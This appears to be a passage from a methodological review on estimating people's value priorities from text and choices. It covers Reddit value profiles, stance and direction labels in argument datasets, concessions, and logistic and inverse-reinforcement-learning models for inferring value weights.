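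Other kinds of graded score have similar problems. Chopra's prototype measured how closely each utterance resembled example sentences for 20 values. One speaker described a constant balance between staying ahead with new ideas and thinking about long-term impact. The prototype gave innovation 0.594, leadership 0.490 and sustainability 0.484. At that stage it kept only the top two values, so it dropped sustainability, the long-term side of the balance, which scored just 0.006 below leadership. Keeping all three scores would have preserved both sides, but it wouldn't have shown which one the speaker would give up.

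### Value profiles from online comments

Even an unreliable measure of individual priorities might be useful if it worked well enough on average. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) tested this on a large scale. They assumed that people mention a value more often when they prioritize it more, and asked whether people with different patterns of mentions disagree more.

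They began with pairs of comments from five Reddit communities, devoted to Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter (BLM), the US Democrats and the US Republicans. Crowdworkers had already labelled each pair as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. For each still-active writer, they collected up to 1,000 recent posts from anywhere on Reddit and removed those unlikely to concern social issues, such as posts about games. This left 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 people.

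A classifier then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each comment mentioned. To build a person's value profile, van der Meer and colleagues counted the mentions of each value and divided by that person's total. This corrects for how much people write, but not for the topics they choose.

They compared profiles in four ways. One method ranks the values in each profile by frequency and checks every pair of values to see whether the two people rank it the same way:

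similarity = 1 − (2 × number of pairs ranked differently ÷ total number of pairs)

Ten values make 45 pairs. If two people rank nine of these pairs differently, their similarity is 1 − 18/45, or 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

If differences in priorities lead to disagreement, and the profiles capture those priorities, people who disagree should have less similar profiles than people who agree. Van der Meer and colleagues tested this 100 times, once for each combination of five communities, four similarity measures and five minimum numbers of value mentions. They reported each result as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. They took a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence that disagreeing pairs were less similar, and one below a third as evidence of no difference.

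van der Meer and colleagues found evidence for the expected difference in only six of the 100 tests, and most of the tests favoured no difference. Five of the six positive results came from the BLM community, with Bayes factors of up to 17.5. The researchers suggest that a link is easier to find there because people's profiles varied more. The sixth came from the Brexit community, and they consider it less reliable because few people there had enough value mentions to be included.

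The positive results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the five BLM tests reuse many of the same people and comments and are closer to one finding than to five. Even a dependable link between profiles and disagreement wouldn't prove that the profiles measure priorities. People who spend their time on different topics will have different profiles, and they may also differ in politics, age or experience in ways that lead them to disagree.

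The negative results don't settle whether the profiles are accurate either, because disagreement is a fairly indirect test of accuracy. People with the same priorities can disagree about facts, and van der Meer and colleagues found comment pairs in which neither person was reasoning from values. Some profiles also contained too few mentions to be informative.

The classifier may also have introduced errors. Its macro F1 of 0.79 comes from test data in which all ten values were equally common, and van der Meer and colleagues didn't test it on Reddit comments. Borenstein and colleagues criticise this omission and add that the profiles don't distinguish comments that favour a value from comments hostile to it. Stimulation, which means excitement and novelty, was among the two most frequent values in all five communities, which looks odd because they mostly discuss politics.

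Van der Meer and colleagues also used the profiles to predict whether two people would agree. Adding the profiles to the text of the comments improved a BERT model's predictions only slightly. Adding a summary of the words each person typically uses also helped, so the improvement from the profiles may have little to do with values.

In a separate experiment, 26 people completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and said whether they agreed with each of 22 Reddit comments, giving 572 judgments. The researchers compared each participant's self-reported value profile with the profile they had estimated for the comment's writer. Most of the tests were inconclusive. Two tests, both on comments from the Democrats' community, supported the expected link between similar values and agreement, with Bayes factors of 6.5 and 3.1.

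Van der Meer and colleagues note that self-reports changed most results from "no difference" to "undecided", and conclude that the estimated profiles need careful checking. The smaller sample could explain this change, because less data makes an undecided result more likely. The self-reports were also noisy. The questionnaire has two items for most values, and people answered both items reasonably consistently only for conformity.

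In this experiment, nobody both completed the questionnaire and had their own comments counted, so the experiment can't show whether the two methods give the same person the same priorities.

Borenstein and colleagues compared mentions of values with survey results, but for whole populations. In Reddit communities for US states, people mentioned tradition more in states where surveys showed more conservatives (a correlation of 0.55) and more religious people (0.63). These counts may match the surveys because people in religious states talk about religion more, whatever priority each of them gives to tradition. Across 32 countries, the average correlation between mentions of all ten values and Schwartz's questionnaire results was close to zero (−0.03). The researchers suggest that Reddit users differ from the people who answered the questionnaires, and that people react to one another online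 in ways that they don't in a survey.

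## Adding stance and direction of effect

The two writers who disagree about social media agree that it serves comfort and sets back politeness. Their arguments would get identical labels even if annotators marked the direction of each effect. The writers differ only in their conclusions, so a researcher who wants to know their priorities needs each writer's conclusion as well as the effects on each value.

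It is easy to confuse three facts about an argument here, partly because researchers use the word "stance" for more than one of them:

- Stance, in the datasets of arguments, is whether a premise supports or opposes a conclusion.
- Direction of effect is whether a text presents a value as served or set back. Yeste and Rosso call this stance too.
- Endorsement is whether the writer really holds the conclusion.

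### What stance adds to a label

Schroter and colleagues give an example from the extended 2023 dataset. Its conclusion is "We should ban whaling", its premise is that whaling is part of many cultures, and its labels are tradition and interpersonal conformity.

| Question | Answer for the whaling argument | Does the dataset record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the premise support or oppose a ban? | It opposes a ban | Yes |
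| Would a ban serve tradition or set it back? | Set it back | No, but a reader can infer it |
| Does the writer oppose a ban? | Unknown | No |

The label "tradition" could support either side until we add the stance, which shows that it counts against the ban, because annotators chose values that might justify the argument. But tradition is only one reason against the ban, and nothing in the record shows that it outweighs the reasons for one. Schroter and colleagues also mention the opposite argument, that whaling is wiping out species for little in return, which appeals to the protection of nature. Someone could accept both premises and still either support or oppose the ban.

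Stance is still useful because sorting a topic's arguments by stance shows which values people invoke on each side, and so which trade-offs to ask about.

### Values attained and constrained

ValueEval'24, the collection of sentences from news and manifestos, records direction of effect. According to *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024), more than 70 value scholars marked each value they found as attained, constrained or unclear. They chose "unclear" in about 0.2% of cases.

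Yunis (2024), in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, quotes two sentences labeled "universalism: concern", which covers justice. In one, relatives of people killed in the Troubles meet to mourn and to campaign for justice, and the value is attained. In the other, relatives had hoped for justice for dead family members but never got it, and the value is constrained. Both groups want justice, so "constrained" describes what happened to the value and doesn't mean that the speaker opposes it.

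The marks also describe events rather than options. Touché, the series of competitions that included ValueEval'24, explains in *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) that a value is attained if whatever the sentence describes helps to fulfil it. In "Burglaries rose after the town cut its police patrols", security is constrained, but the sentence is an argument for patrols. In the whaling premise, an annotator would likely mark tradition as attained because whaling keeps a custom alive, although a ban would set tradition back. Before using these marks to study priorities, a researcher has to work out how each one bears on the option under discussion.

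Software identifies direction fairly well. Kiesel and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.83 in the 2024 competition, compared with 0.81 for plain BERT and 0.52 for random guessing. Finding the values was much harder. The best score was 0.39, from a system that read the texts in their original languages.

The direction score covers only values that the annotators had already marked, so it doesn't measure how well a system finds them. Suppose a system finds 40% of the values and gets the direction right for 83% of those. It then gets both the value and its direction right for about 33% of all the values. In a sentence where two values conflict, it would get both values and their directions right about 11% of the time if its errors were independent.

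The top-ranked system for direction can't represent a trade-off, because it predicts a single direction for the whole sentence. Yunis trained it on sentences with no more than one value. If a sentence presents security as attained and freedom as constrained, the system will get one wrong. This lowered its score in the competition only slightly, because so few sentences carry more than one value. Another team gave its model the name of the value along with the sentence, so that it could predict different directions for two values in one sentence. That system scored 0.82 and would suit a study of trade-offs better, although its score is an average over mostly single-value sentences and doesn't show how well it handles trade-offs.

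### Marking whether a value supports an action

Direction is easier to use when it links a value to a particular action. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of such links, ValuePrism, from 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demo of Delphi, a system for moral judgment. GPT-4 listed values, rights and duties relevant to each situation and marked whether each supports the action, opposes it or could do either. If the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it. In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators accepted 87% of these marks.

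Sorensen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to do the same job. Crowdworkers judged about 92% of its marks correct, almost the same share as for GPT-4. Its marks change with the details of the situation. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could support or oppose the kiss, but it opposes it once the description adds that Marco doesn't agree. Health hardly matters until the description adds that Marco is sick.

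Kaleido can also combine its marks into an overall score for an action:

score = sum over all values of (relevance × direction)

Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and opposes the lie (−1), while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and supports it (+1). The model's score is −0.1, slightly against lying.

The method uses a value's relevance in place of the weight a person would give it. Sorensen and colleagues trained the model to distinguish values that GPT-4 had listed for a situation from values it had listed for other situations. Its relevance scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who considered a value relevant. Even a perfect measure of relevance wouldn't be a weight, since a person can consider honesty highly relevant to a white lie and still tell it. Users can set a value's weight to zero, but the method doesn't estimate anyone's weights.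 Its scores agreed with human moral judgments 78% and 75% of the time on two test sets, where always giving the most common answer would achieve about 50%. On two others, they did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

Kaleido may be more useful for finding trade-offs than for settling them. When its marks conflicted, the situation was more likely to be labelled ambiguous or controversial in other datasets. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people's judgments in such cases depend on which value they prioritise, so these are good cases to ask people about.

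*ValueNet* (2021) instead relies on human annotators for the direction of effect. They recorded their attitude toward each short social scenario with one value in mind. Considering one value at a time makes the direction clear, but annotators don't weigh values against each other.

The more recent *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) grades direction from strong support to strong resistance. One language model finds the values in a text, and another judges how far the text promotes or demotes each, using evidence such as emphasis, emotional tone and repetition. These cues show how a writer treats a value, which is different from how much an action affects it. *Value Lens* might well grade the example of the relatives who never got justice as "strong support" for universalism, although ValueEval'24 marks the value as constrained. It could also give a passionate speech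 about a small loss a stronger grade than a flat report of a disaster.

de la Cruz Fernández and colleagues expect the grades to improve decision-making, but the accuracy figures they report are only for finding the values, where Value Lens reached a macro F1 of 0.30. Nobody should use the grades as effect sizes without further testing.

### Whether the writer means it

Neither stance nor direction shows that a writer believes the conclusion. In the 2023 dataset, the comments on EU proposals come closest to showing this, because their writers recorded their own opinions.

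Some researchers instruct language models to separate what people endorse from what they merely mention. *Values in the Wild* (2025) extracts values from users' conversations with an AI assistant. Its prompt excludes questions that express no value judgment, as well as values in text the user shared for editing but didn't write. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) has a model list up to five principles that an author endorses, leaving out viewpoints the author only quotes or fully rejects. The model then ranks the principles by their importance to the author's final position rather than by how often they appear.

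These instructions prevent some obvious mistakes, but they can't be used to identify a debater who sounds sincere while arguing an assigned side, because the text may look the same as a sincere argument. A researcher needs evidence from outside the argument, such as a private vote, to tell the difference.

### What an endorsement implies about weights

Suppose we know which option a person endorses, which values it serves and sets back, and how large each effect is. Suppose also that people add up weighted effects, as the driver does when choosing a route.

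1. Compared with not taking it, the option serves each value i in a group P by an amount pᵢ, and sets back each value j in a group D by an amount dⱼ.
2. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the person's weights for these values, the total gain is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over P, and the total loss is the sum of wⱼdⱼ over D.
3. The person endorses the option, so the gain must be at least as large as the loss:

Σ wᵢpᵢ (over P) ≥ Σ wⱼdⱼ (over D)

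This inequality doesn't show which value matters more to the person. Suppose someone gives comfort a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 2, and believes that social media raises comfort by 3 and lowers politeness by 1. The gain is 1 × 3 = 3 and the loss is 2 × 1 = 2, so this person endorses social media even though they give politeness twice the weight of comfort.

The endorsement does set a limit. With one value on each side, the sacrificed value's weight can't exceed the other's by more than the ratio of gain to loss:

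| Gain in comfort | Loss of politeness | What endorsing social media implies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Politeness counts at most three times as much as comfort |
| 1 | 1 | Politeness counts at most as much as comfort |
| 1 | 3 | Politeness counts at most a third as much as comfort |

An endorsement is therefore most informative when a person accepts a large loss for a small gain. If they reject the option, the same ratio becomes a minimum. Asking about different stakes can narrow the range between the two limits.

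The more values there are on one side of the inequality, the less we can infer about the weight of each. Suppose someone endorses a lockdown that serves health and equality by 1 each and sets back freedom by 1. Their weights for health and equality must add up to at least their weight for freedom. Freedom could still have the highest weight, for example 1.5 if health and equality each have a weight of 1.

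An argument that mentions no loss gives no limit. If the record contains just the whaling argument, the inequality requires only that tradition's weight times some amount be at least zero, which is true of everyone who gives tradition any weight.

The inequality also shows why a value's importance to a conclusion is a poor guide to its priority. In the social-media example, comfort contributes 3 to the decision and politeness contributes 2, even though the person gives politeness more weight. The ranking in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* could correctly put comfort first, because comfort mattered more to the final position.

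*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) starts from material closer to a full record. It gives a language model everyday dilemmas with two options, each listed with three benefits and three costs. The model then labels each option with the single core value it upholds. For the inequality, a researcher would want to keep the lists, label the value behind every benefit and cost, and estimate the size of each.

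### When the inequality can mislead

The inequality is reliable only if the writer really endorses the option, has stated every consideration that affected the decision, and believes the effects are the size the researcher assumes. Written arguments often fail all three conditions.

Suppose a crowdworker writes one argument for a whaling ban and one against it, and both mention tradition and nature. If we read each argument as the worker's own view, the first implies that the ban's weighted gain for nature is at least as large as its weighted loss for tradition, and the second implies the reverse. Both can be true only if the gain and loss are exactly equal. If this happens on every topic, the worker was most likely following instructions. A debater assigned to only one side doesn't contradict themselves this way, so to tell whether the speech reflects the debater's own view, the researcher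 would have to compare it with what the debater says privately.

Missing considerations are harder to spot. Suppose a woman gives politeness twice the weight of comfort, and social media raises comfort by 3 and lowers politeness by 1. Those two values together favor social media, but she opposes it because it keeps her children awake. She writes only about convenience and rudeness, so the researcher wrongly concludes that she gives politeness at least three times the weight of comfort. If she elsewhere accepts a loss of 1 in politeness for a gain of 2.5 in comfort, the ratio can be at most 2.5, which contradicts that conclusion. But if the same unstated concern affects everything she writes, the inferred limits on the ratio may be consistent and still wrong. Asking her what would change her mind might reveal the concern.

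Almost every text describes effect sizes in words such as "much easier" rather than in numbers. A researcher who treats every effect as equal to 1 will read any endorsement with one value on each side as a ranking of those values, which makes the driver on the highway look like someone who puts sustainability first. The researcher would also wrongly attribute a disagreement to values when two people have identical weights but one expects social media to make people far ruder than the other does.

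Varying the assumed effect sizes tests whether a ranking depends on them. If comfort ranks above politeness when the two effects are assumed equal, but not when the assumed gain in comfort is doubled, the ranking depends on a guess. Weights that jump from topic to topic are another warning sign, although they don't show what went wrong. The person may have hidden a consideration or exaggerated an effect. Their priorities may also depend on context, or they may not add up weighted effects at all.

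### Sentences that show a trade-off

The most informative sentences mention what the writer is willing to give up. Many are concessions, in which a writer grants a point against their own position but keeps the position. *Ma(r)king concessions in English and German* gives the example of someone who agrees that Windows is cheap but wouldn't buy it because it has many bugs. The sentence includes a benefit, a drawback and a decision. If it is sincere and complete, the only missing information is how large the benefit and drawback are.

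*Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of long-form public debate, labels concessions and rebuttals separately, a distinction that matters for inferring priorities. A paragraph is a concession if the writer acknowledges that an opposing concern has real force, for instance that a reform would impose short-term costs on rural hospitals. It is a rebuttal if the writer argues that the concern doesn't hold up. Someone who concedes the costs and still supports the reform accepts a loss, which shows that they rank what the reform would achieve above what it would sacrifice. If they instead deny that the hospitals would suffer, their support doesn't show how they would rank the two.

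*Argument Collapse* labels whole paragraphs, which suits concessions that run over several sentences, and a paragraph can have both labels. These labels identify moves in an argument. To use them as evidence about priorities, a researcher would still have to add the value on each side and the direction of each effect.

Searching for concessions using words such as "but" and "while" would bring in many false matches. *Ma(r)king concessions in English and German* points out that "Charly is quite tall, while his brother is short" only contrasts two people. Speakers may also make real concessions for tactical reasons. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), which asks whether concessions make comments on a Reddit debate forum more persuasive, cites research on how speakers use them to strengthen their own position. For example, a speaker who doesn't care about cost can concede that a product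 is cheap in order to seem fair.

Some methods for measuring the values in language models' responses don't distinguish values a response favors from values it only concedes. *VAL-Bench* (2025) counts a value as supported if a response acknowledges it as relevant, even if the response gives priority to something else. By that rule, "Freedom matters, but the lockdown was right" counts as supporting freedom. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) treats a value as more preferred if its arguments come earlier in a response. But *Argument Collapse* notes that opening paragraphs may concede a point before stating the thesis, in which case the sacrificed value comes first.

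"Even if" can be more informative than an ordinary concession because it gives the writer's verdict at a particular level of loss. Someone who says "I'd support a ban even if it put a thousand whalers out of work" may not expect that many job losses, but would still support the ban if they occurred. This sets a minimum for how much weight they give the ban's benefits relative to jobs, and a larger loss raises that minimum, provided the writer isn't exaggerating. "I'd support a ban unless it put more than a hundred people out of work" is more informative still, because it shows roughly where the writer would switch sides.

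Writers occasionally state a ranking outright, as in "equality matters more than tradition". Such statements can be used without effect sizes, but they are vague. "Safety matters more than privacy here" may mean only that more safety than privacy is at stake, and a person who says health matters more than money will probably still refuse to spend their savings on a slightly better diet.

An extraction prompt can also discard such statements. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) rates how strongly AI responses reflect each value and compares the ratings with a user's profile. Its prompt tells the rater to judge only recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning, and never to raise a score because the text names a value. That makes sense for AI responses, which could otherwise score well by naming the user's values. If applied to people's arguments,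 the same rule could give a low score to "equality matters more than tradition", one of the few sentences in which a writer states a priority directly.

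## Adding choices, reasons and comparisons

People who write arguments rarely mention every option they considered or how large they expect each effect to be. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by giving everyone the same options in a survey, recording what each person chooses and asking why.

### A survey about energy policy

The fullest study to combine value labels with choices uses a Dutch survey from April and May 2020, which was meant to let citizens help shape the energy policy of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and could then give reasons for supporting each policy they had given points to. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 reasons. Liscio and colleagues used these choices and reasons to estimate how each participant ranks values.

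Four annotators had already labelled the values in the reasons and agreed on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept the five that appeared at least 250 times. The table shows how many times annotators found each value in the reasons for each policy.

| Policy | Average points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
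| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 90 | 50 | 349 | 80 | 35 |
| 2. Inhabitants do it themselves | 21.72 | 85 | 29 | 40 | 131 | 305 |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | 102 | 11 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 85 | 269 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| 5. Energy storage for the whole country | 12.96 | 89 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 6. Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 58 | 47 | 3 | 31 | 16 |

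Liscio and colleagues turned these counts into a value-option matrix, which has a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy, meaning the count was at least 20, and a 0 where it isn't. Cost-effectiveness is therefore relevant to all six policies, while self-determination is relevant only to policies 1, 2 and 5, and to policy 5 by a single label.

Everyone starts with the same matrix, so it describes what the participants said as a group. It is also a crude form of grounding, because a 1 doesn't show how much a policy serves the value.

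### Estimating priorities from choices alone

Liscio and colleagues compared five methods. Method C, for "choices", scores each value by adding up the points a person assigned to the policies for which that value is relevant. In their example, a participant gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| Value | Points from relevant policies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 0 + 20 | 100 |
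| Cooperation | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 | 80 |
| Nature and landscape | 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 | 70 |
| Leadership | 10 + 20 + 30 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 10 + 20 + 0 | 30 |

Method C ranks cost-effectiveness first for this person. But it does so for everyone, because a value that is relevant to every policy always gets all 100 points. Other values can at most tie with it. All five values are relevant to "Inhabitants do it themselves", so someone who gives all their points to that policy gets a five-way tie. All five are also relevant to policy 1, and these two policies received more than half of the points on average. Those points raise every score equally, so they don't help to rank the values.

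The matrix also affects the lower ranks, because a value relevant to more policies tends to collect more points. A participant with no preferences, who spread the points evenly, would end up with scores of 100 for cost-effectiveness, 83 for nature, 67 for cooperation, and 50 each for leadership and self-determination. Method C's average ranking for the real participants has the same order, with no clear difference between the last two. Much of that ranking may therefore come from the matrix rather than from people's choices.

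If a value is equally relevant to every option, it gives nobody a reason to prefer one option to another, so choices can't show how much anyone cares about it. The value that Method C ranks first is the one the choices are least informative about. The policies presumably differ in cost, but a matrix of ones and zeros can't represent the difference.

### Adding the reasons

The other four methods use people's written reasons. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If people choose by deliberating about their values, those values should show up in their explanations. Some psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, argue that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this view but set it aside because they are interested in deliberation.

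- Method M, for "motivations", ignores the points and ranks values by how often a person's reasons mention them.
- Method TB starts from the ranking based on choices and uses the reasons only to break ties. If two values both score 80 and the person mentions just one of them, that value goes first.
- Method MC changes the person's matrix when a reason conflicts with the ranking based on choices.
- Method MO changes the matrix when a person's reasons for different policies conflict with each other.

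Suppose the participant with the scores above explains their 30 points for the market by mentioning only leadership. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank above leadership, and both are relevant to this policy according to the matrix, but the participant mentioned neither. MC therefore treats both as irrelevant to this person's choice and subtracts 30 points from each. Cost-effectiveness falls to 70, level with nature, and cooperation falls to 50, which moves leadership up to third place.

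MO resolves a different conflict, in which a participant's reasons imply opposite rankings of two values. Suppose the participant mentions leadership for policy 1 and self-determination for policy 2, although the matrix marks both values as relevant to both policies. The first reason suggests that leadership matters more, and the second suggests that self-determination does. MO therefore counts each value only for the policy where the participant mentioned it. Self-determination loses 10 points and falls to 20, while leadership loses 20 and falls to 40. The ranking stays the same, and cost-effectiveness remains first because nobody mentioned it.

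Both methods can remove 1s from the matrix but can't add them. If a participant supports the storage plan because it encourages cooperation, MC takes the plan's points away from cost-effectiveness but doesn't give them to cooperation, because the matrix doesn't link cooperation to that plan.

Liscio and colleagues also combined three of the methods, applying MO, then MC, then TB. This reduced the number of ones in a participant's matrix from 21 to about 16 on average.

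### Do the estimates match human judgement?

To compare the methods, Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators to read each participant's choices and reasons and judge which of two values the participant put first. The evaluators could also answer that the values were equal or that they didn't know. They were familiar with values and this survey, but the researchers hadn't told them how the methods worked.

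The evaluators read everything a participant wrote and judged which value came first for that person. They answered "I do not know" in 281 of 1,047 judgements (about 27%). Both gave a definite answer for 269 comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 of these (45%). Kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does, was 0.247.

On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did nearly as well as the combined method. MC also clearly improved on choices alone, but MO did slightly worse. Most of the improvement seems to come from the reasons, and the points add little to them.

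This is good evidence that the methods' estimates largely match how people interpret the reasons, but weaker evidence that they match participants' real priorities, because the evaluators relied on the same reasons. If a participant who cared mainly about money wrote about nature because it sounded better, the method and the evaluators would make the same mistake. The survey didn't ask participants to rank the values, so there was no independent ranking to compare the estimates with. Liscio and colleagues recognise that outside judges limit the validity of their results and say that consulting the participants would be the most effective solution.

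The figure of 2.64 may also overstate the combined method's advantage. The researchers chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure how much the methods differ on a typical pair. They also compared the combined method with one that puts cost-effectiveness first for everyone, so part of the gain may come from correcting a poor matrix.

The choice of method would matter to the municipality. On average, leadership ranks first when only reasons are used, but last, along with self-determination, when only choices are used. The combined method ranks cost-effectiveness and nature highest, with no clear difference between them. Leadership may rank high in the reasons partly because of the survey's wording. About 76% of its labels come from the policy called "The municipality takes the lead", and people explaining their support for such a policy can hardly avoid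 mentioning leadership. Giving everyone the same options removes differences in topic between people, but the options still influence which values they mention.

### Choosing whom to question

A researcher with thousands of participants can't ask everyone to clarify their answers. Liscio and colleagues proposed questioning the people whose rankings from choices and from reasons differ most, because these conflicts might reveal the biggest mistakes. They measured the difference by comparing the two rankings for every pair of values. A pair adds 2 to the total if the rankings put the two values in opposite orders, and 1 if only one ranking ties them. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible total is 20.

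A simulation tested this. A classifier first learned from the labelled reasons of 10% of the participants, then received the reasons of about 39 more people in each round, as if they had confirmed what they meant. Choosing people by this distance worked no better than choosing them at random, and no better overall than the standard strategy of choosing the reasons the classifier classified with the least confidence.

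This could be due to how the distance treats missing information. If a participant's reasons mention none of the five values, method M returns a five-way tie, which has a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties. The average distance was 8, so people who wrote very little looked more conflicted than average. The strategy did tend to choose people who had given few reasons. A better strategy might separate the two cases, asking some people for a missing reason and others about a conflict.

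The study also suggests how much classifier errors affect the final rankings. When Liscio and colleagues replaced the annotators' labels with predicted ones, the combined method's rankings changed by an average distance of 1.88, slightly less than the distance produced by swapping one pair of values. Some participants' rankings changed much more. The classifier had trained on the same reasons it labelled in this test, so the changes would probably be larger with new reasons.

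### Narrowing the range with more choices

All five methods produce an ordering. To estimate weights, a researcher has to know how large the effects are and see how people's choices change as the effects vary.

In the social-media example, someone accepts social media when it raises comfort by 3 and lowers politeness by 1, but refuses when the gain in comfort is only 1. By the earlier inequality, this person gives politeness between 1 and 3 times as much weight as comfort.

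The next question should test a ratio inside that range. If the person accepts a gain of 2 for a loss of 1, their ratio is between 1 and 2. If they refuse, it is between 2 and 3. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so a few answers give a fairly precise ratio.

This works only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the true ratio is 2, but the person misreads the second question and accepts when the gain is 1. The researcher concludes that the ratio is at most 1, and then searches a range that doesn't contain 2. People also hesitate when two options are nearly equal, and may answer the same question differently a week later.

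### Allowing for inconsistent answers

Economists deal with this by using random-utility models, which assume that people choose the option worth most to them, but that its worth includes a random amount as well as the weighted effects. One common version, the logistic model, gives the probability that a person chooses option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D)), where D = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

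Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the effects of the two options on value i, and wᵢ is the person's weight for that value. D is the weighted advantage of A over B. When D is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and the larger D is, the more likely they are to choose A. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same formula, which they call the Bradley–Terry model.

The table shows the probabilities for someone who gives comfort a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 2.

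| Gain in comfort | Loss of politeness | D | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |

A researcher has to work in the other direction, from answers to weights. Rearranging the formula gives D as the natural logarithm of the odds of accepting:

1. If the person accepts 73% of the time when the gain is 3, the odds are 73 to 27 and D is about 1. So 3 × (comfort's weight) − (politeness's weight) = 1.
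2. If they accept 27% of the time when the gain is 1, D is about −1. So (comfort's weight) − (politeness's weight) = −1.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2 × (comfort's weight) = 2. Comfort's weight is therefore 1, and politeness's weight is 2.

Because people don't want to answer the same question a hundred times, researchers vary the effects from question to question and use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that make the person's answers most probable. A few mistaken answers then make the estimate less certain, but they don't rule out the correct weights.

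Only the ratio between the weights measures the person's priorities. If both weights double, to 2 and 4, the person still switches at a gain of 2, but the top and bottom probabilities become 88% and 12%. Larger weights mean more consistent answers, which could come from caring more about both values or from reading the questions more carefully. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare two people's raw weights for politeness, but they can compare the ratios if both people's effects are measured on the same scales.

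### When comparisons don't settle the weights

Some sets of comparisons leave the weights open however many answers a researcher collects.

One cause is that two values always change together. If every option that raises comfort by 1 also raises efficiency by 1, D depends only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1 and 3 predict the same choices as weights of 3 and 1. The researcher has to include some options that serve one value without the other, even if such options are unusual in real life.

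The model also handles absolute priorities poorly. Someone might refuse to give up any safety for comfort, however large the gain. If the most we offer is 10 units of comfort for 1 unit of safety, their refusal shows that a unit of safety counts at least ten times as much as a unit of comfort, but we can't tell whether the ratio is 11 or they would refuse any trade. If every answer favours safety in this way, logistic regression has no best finite estimate, because raising the weight for safety always makes the answers slightly more probable. Software may still report a very large weight, but this only means that the person refused every trade we offered.

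A third problem arises when the effects are unknown. Doubling the expected loss of politeness and halving the weight on politeness leaves D unchanged, so choices alone can't separate the effect from the weight. The researcher needs evidence, independent of the person's overall choice, about the effect on each value.

### Learning the effects as well as the weights

Two papers from February 2026 show how to get that evidence. Their methods learn a grounding from comparisons on one value at a time, and weights from how people act or what they prefer overall.

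In the first paper, which includes the driver's choice between two routes, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with experts' comparisons. For each pair of routes, for example, an expert gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much more efficient one is than the other. A neural network then learns to give routes scores that reproduce these numbers. The researchers ask for the size of the difference because, as the driver's choice showed, an ordering isn't enough. Where exact numbers aren't available, they suggest asking people to rate each option on a simple scale and calculating the differences from the ratings.

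They prove that, if training succeeds and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by the same constant for every option, which doesn't affect any choice. The chain is needed because, if no comparison linked the routes in one town to those in another, each town's scores could shift by a different constant.

The researchers then use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate each agent's weights from its behaviour. An algorithm adjusts the weights until a simulated agent using them acts like the observed agent.

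They tested both steps on two simulated tasks. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). For example, evacuating a building in a severe fire serves proximity but may conflict with professionalism. In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

For the firefighters, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones, and the model predicted more than 99% of preferences between randomly chosen courses of action. For the drivers, it predicted at least 95% of preferences, but some of the weights were wrong:

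| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver gave sustainability no weight and efficiency twice the weight of comfort. The model gave sustainability some weight and made the other two nearly equal, yet it predicted 95% of the driver's preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that sustainability and efficiency tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can account for the same routes. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the weights are right. If electric cars broke the link between fuel use and speed, the learned weights could predict preferences less accurately.

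These tests were also easier than real ones would be. The simulated agents added up weighted effects, as the model assumes, and the experts' comparisons contained no errors. When estimating weights, the researchers gave the algorithm each agent's full decision rule instead of a limited sample of its behaviour. They say it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data.

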